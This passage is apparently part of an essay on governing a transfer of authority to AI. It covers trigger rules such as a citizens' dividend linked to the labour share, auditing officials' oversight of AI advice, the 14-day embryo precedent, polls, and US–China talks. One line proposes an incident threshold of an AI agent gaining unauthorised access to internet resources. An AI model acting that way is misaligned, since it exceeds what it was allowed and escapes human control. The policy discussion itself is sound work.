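Forethought points out that, by default, the future is likely to fall far short of what it could be, so a handover only has to do better than that. A wise successor might also correct its mistakes better than people correct theirs. But someone who believes this can still wait and learn more. If the future could last a billion years, delaying a handover for a century would use up a ten-millionth of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of losing such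 a future by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

That calculation assumes that people can wait. If a rival would build a worse successor in the meantime, waiting could lose the future too. So even for someone certain that AI would be worth more than humanity, the case for an early handover depends on Sutton's claim that nobody can stop the race.

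## How a society could decide in advance

A society that can't stop a race can still settle some questions before the race ends. Parents name guardians for their children without knowing when they will die, because by the time anyone needs the answer they won't be there to give it. People who may lose their influence have a similar reason to decide early. They can settle:

- Ends, such as a decent living for everyone, or the power to remove a government.
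- Limits on what anyone may do, such as a ban on AI systems holding public office.
- Procedures for later decisions. For example, a constitution could require a referendum before a government gave an AI command of the army.
- Policies that begin only under stated conditions. A trigger rule is a policy that people adopt now and that takes effect when a stated measurement crosses a stated threshold.

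People can agree most easily on ends, but ends settle little by themselves. A minister who delegates everything to AI and one who delegates nothing can both claim to serve the public. Limits are more definite, but they may forbid the wrong thing. Trigger rules partly solve Collingridge's dilemma, because a legislature can commit itself while it still has the power to do so and bear most of the burden only if the harm occurs.

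People may also find it easier to agree before they know how they will fare. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people choose fairer rules when they can't predict their own position under them. A 30-year-old accountant who can't tell whether AI will make her rich or unemployable has much more reason to want insurance than someone who already owns a tenth of an AI company.

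### A trigger rule for income

A trigger rule has four parts: a measurement, a threshold, an action and a responsible body. American unemployment insurance includes such a rule. The measurement is the share of insured workers in a state who are claiming benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. If it reaches 5% and is at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years, the state must extend benefits by up to 13 weeks. The federal Department of Labor publishes the figures, and the extension doesn't require a vote by any legislature.

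A rule about obsolescence could work the same way:

- Measurement: the labour share, averaged over three years.
- Threshold: 50%. Kulveit and colleagues note that the American share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so this would be a large departure.
- Action: when the average falls below the threshold, a quarter of corporate tax goes to a citizens' dividend, in equal payments.
- Responsible body: the statistics office publishes the average, and the treasury must then pay.

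In a country of 10 million people that collects $40 billion a year in corporate tax, the dividend would be $10 billion, or $1,000 each. Suppose the labour share falls quickly:

| Year | Labour share | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | |
| 2 | 55% | |
| 3 | 51% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 47% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 42% | 46.7% |
| 6 | 36% | 41.7% |

The share drops below 50% in year 4, but the average does so only in year 5. If the statistics office needs most of another year to produce a reliable figure, the first payment arrives in year 7, after the people it was meant to help have waited three years. Averaging prevents one odd year from triggering the rule, but it also delays the payment.

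A second threshold, based on speed, would shorten the wait. If a fall of five points in two years also counted, the country would meet the condition in year 3. The treasury could then make provisional payments using payroll tax records, which arrive monthly, and correct the amount later. But thresholds that compare the present with the recent past stop working when bad conditions last. After the 2008 financial crisis, American unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer 120% of its earlier average, and Congress had to let states compare it with an older year. So once a speed threshold has started the dividend, payments should continue until the share itself recovers.

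Companies can also change the measured labour share through accounting alone. Suppose wages make up 48% of national income. If owners relabel 3% of national income from profits to salaries for themselves, the labour share rises to 51% and nobody gets a dividend. Owners also relabel pay as profit. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this caused about a third of the fall in the American corporate labour share since 1978. In Ireland, national output grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved intellectual property there. Under a rule based on labour's share of that output, this accounting change could have counted as mass automation.

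One remedy is to count each person's pay only up to a limit, such as ten times the median wage, so that a few enormous salaries can't hide a general decline. Irish statisticians responded to distortion in their national income figures by publishing a second measure that leaves much of it out. The statistics office needs the authority to make such corrections, and enough independence to make them even when the treasury doesn't want to pay.

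The hardest failure to prevent is repeal. In year 7 the treasury would have to divert $10 billion from other spending. Congress faced a similar problem with a 1997 formula that cut the fees Medicare paid to doctors whenever spending grew too fast. It overrode the cuts 17 times and abolished the formula in 2015.

A legislature could make repeal harder by paying a small dividend from the start, so that voters would have something to lose. Alaska cut its dividend anyway, so this may not be enough. A rule could also delay any repeal until after the next election, so that voters could first remove the politicians responsible. If the rule were an ordinary law, the legislature could repeal it too, so it would have to be in the constitution.

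### What to measure

The labour share would be a poor measure of whether people still choose what to invent, or whether the state could ignore them. Other measurements track these losses of influence more closely, but each can mislead.

| Measurement | What a change could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | People earn less of what the economy produces | Owners relabel profits as salaries, or the reverse |
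| Part of government revenue that comes from wages | The state depends less on its citizens' work | It moves whenever tax rates change |
| Output lost during strikes and AI outages | Whether a sector still needs its people or its machines | Both are short, and companies can live off stocks |
| How often officials overrule AI advice | Whether officials still judge for themselves | A low rate can mean good advice or inattentive officials |
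| Share of publicly funded research projects that a person first proposed | Who sets the goals of technological progress | Researchers may put their names to an AI's idea |

In the invented economy, automation reduces the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages from 75% to 18%. A government that wanted to hide this could cut its tax on capital income from 15% to 3%. The share would then rise to about 53%, although the government would be poorer and no worker would be better off. Statisticians could prevent this by calculating the share at constant tax rates.

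Officials can overrule AI at the same rate whether or not they have real authority. Two ministries might each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 20, a rate of 2%. In the first, the officials have real authority: the AI made 20 mistakes and they found them all. In the second, they don't, because the AI made 100 mistakes and they rejected 20 recommendations more or less at random, only two of which were mistaken.

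An auditor could distinguish careful officials from those who reject AI recommendations at random by planting errors, much as a labour inspector could add unjustified dismissals to a manager's list. If the auditor planted 50, careful officials would reject nearly all of them, while those rejecting at random would catch about one. The results could also be used in a trigger rule. If officials missed more than a fifth of the planted errors for six months, the national audit office would make the ministry decide a tenth of its cases without AI until they improved. Such a rule would protect people's control over decisions, which a dividend would not do.

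The last row of the table is the most relevant to the goals of progress and the least reliable. Funding agencies could ask applicants where an idea came from, but a researcher who has talked to an AI all week may not know.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Embryo research provides the main precedent for setting a limit before anyone can reach it. In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. A year later, an ethics board advising the American government proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, when nobody could keep an embryo alive for much more than a week.

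The committee had a biological reason for the limit. At around day 15 a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the body begins to take shape there. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to regard it as one individual. Warnock also wanted the limit set in days because anyone could count them and a court could enforce it.

The 14-day limit barely restricted researchers at first, and it helped them win permission to work. In 1985 British members of parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to allow research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made 14 days the legal maximum. Other countries adopted the same limit.

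In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, then ended their experiments because of the 14-day limit. That year, Insoo Hyun and colleagues argued in *Nature* for revisiting the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work and recommended judging them case by case. The Health Council of the Netherlands proposed raising the limit to 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same figure in 2024.

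Researchers learned that a clear limit could let them work legally for decades. Opponents had taken the limit for a moral boundary, but learned that many scientists considered it provisional. Supporters of extending the limit can reply that nobody in 1984 knew what studying the third and fourth weeks might reveal about miscarriage and birth defects, so reopening the question was a proper response to new facts. By 2023 laboratories were using stem cells to grow structures that resembled embryos of about 14 days. These structures were made without fertilisation, and laws written for embryos did not clearly cover them. A company could similarly avoid a limit on AI by building something that the legal definition did not cover.

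This history is encouraging because both teams obeyed the limit when it finally required them to give something up. But few laboratories could do the work, and no army wanted the results. Breaking a limit on AI might give a country a military advantage, where breaking this one would have given it some knowledge of early pregnancy. The lawmakers of 1990 also left open what evidence would justify a change, so the debate over the number of days became a debate over whether to reopen the question. A limit on AI could specify that evidence from the start.

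### What the public says

Polls suggest that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but the size of the majority depends on the options the poll offers. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI at least until it is shown to be safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop it, while the other 34% would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

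Only 5% supported what the institute described as the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

That figure counts everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people with no opinion, as an opponent of the race. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban, so independent polls are better evidence.

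Several appeared in September and October 2026, after the AI hacking incidents:

- Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The rest were unsure or didn't answer.
- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose slowing down. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one.
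- The Associated Press and NORC asked about the speed of development. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the answers as 64% "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".
- YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to compete with China.

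The CBS and Quinnipiac results don't necessarily conflict, because someone can support a stop until evaluators have done their work and still oppose a permanent one. On automation, about 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to protect the workforce, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control.

They were less clear about which humans should decide. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). A truck driver told the AP that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

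A citizens' assembly gives a small group, picked by lottery to resemble the population, time to hear experts and argue, whereas polls collect quick answers from people who may never have thought about the question. In November 2023, the People's Panel on AI brought together 11 members of the British public to follow events around the government's AI Safety Summit for several days. They asked for a global body that would include citizens, a role for citizens in British AI policy, and help for workers whose jobs would change. A Belgian panel of 60 people met over three weekends in 2024 to draw up recommendations on AI, but no government had to follow either panel's advice.

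Ireland shows how an assembly can have more influence. In 2017, 64% of the members of a 99-person assembly voted to propose allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. Parliament then left the final decision to the electorate by calling a referendum, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban in 2018.

### Who should decide

Legislatures are the obvious bodies to adopt a trigger rule because they control taxes and can hold hearings, but they act slowly. The Centre for Future Generations expects the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend, and wants governments to employ more technical experts and review their rules more often. It also warns that AI companies could threaten to withdraw their services from a region to win concessions, as large technology companies have done before.

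A referendum gives a decision more authority, but voters can only accept or reject the proposal on the ballot, and a rich industry can spend heavily on the campaign. Referendums are better suited to questions such as whether AI may ever command the army than to technical ones such as how to calculate the labour share.

Companies can act fastest because they can halt a training run without asking anyone. Some of their leaders also share the public's worries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. But a company that keeps a promise to hold back can lose customers to competitors, and the public can't vote its directors out.

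These differences suggest choosing who decides according to how hard the decision would be to undo. A company can set its own testing schedule. A legislature should decide who receives income from automation. An irreversible transfer of authority needs the consent of the electorate, preferably after an assembly has examined it. If a country can't maintain a limit on its own, its government also needs an agreement with its rivals.

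### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so it calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans but said only that it respected the American wording.

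The channel is close to a trigger rule, since each government would alert the other when something went wrong. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests the threshold could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

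Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

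However, VOA notes that the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

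An officer who approves an AI's target list in ten seconds is "involved", so the agreement's wording could protect her formal authority while leaving her little real control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions people must make. A stronger agreement would set a minimum review time and require officers to see the evidence behind a recommendation, though neither country could easily check that the other complied.

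Wider limits look unlikely for now. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that on the day of the meeting Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Value lock-in

A society that decides too firmly could bind later generations who would choose otherwise. If British legislators had built a machine in 1826 to govern by their values forever, it would still deny women the vote. Sahoo fears that AI systems could make the values of the 2020s permanent in the same way, and adds that any list of values leaves out considerations that people will later find important.

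In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so every law should expire after 19 years, his estimate of how long a generation stayed in the majority. Madison replied that property would be insecure if laws kept expiring, and that later generations also benefit from earlier ones' commitments, such as debts taken on to pay for improvements.

Both arguments apply to AI. A limit on computing could become pointless or harmful within a few years, so it makes sense for the limit to lapse unless a legislature renews it. But workers who give up the power to strike in return for a dividend need a promise that will outlast that power. If the dividend expired after 19 years, its opponents would only have to block renewal, at a time when the recipients might have nothing left to bargain with. Congress let the American ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse this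 way in 2004, after ten years.

Expiry dates should therefore depend on who would gain from a lapse. Permission for an AI system to make public decisions could expire every five years, so anyone who wanted to renew it would have to make the case again. The right to vote and the right to take a decision back from AI should never expire. Later generations could still use those rights to delegate more to AI, but they couldn't vote to restore them once lost.

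Even a permission that expires would be irreversible in practice if nobody could do the work without AI. A benefits office that had dismissed all its caseworkers would have to renew the permission. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that plan for the long term, and a requirement that people deliberate over the most important decisions themselves. He accepts that this would be wasteful by ordinary standards, since the AI might decide faster and better. The benefits office would have to pay some caseworkers to keep deciding claims by hand, even in years when the AI made no mistakes.
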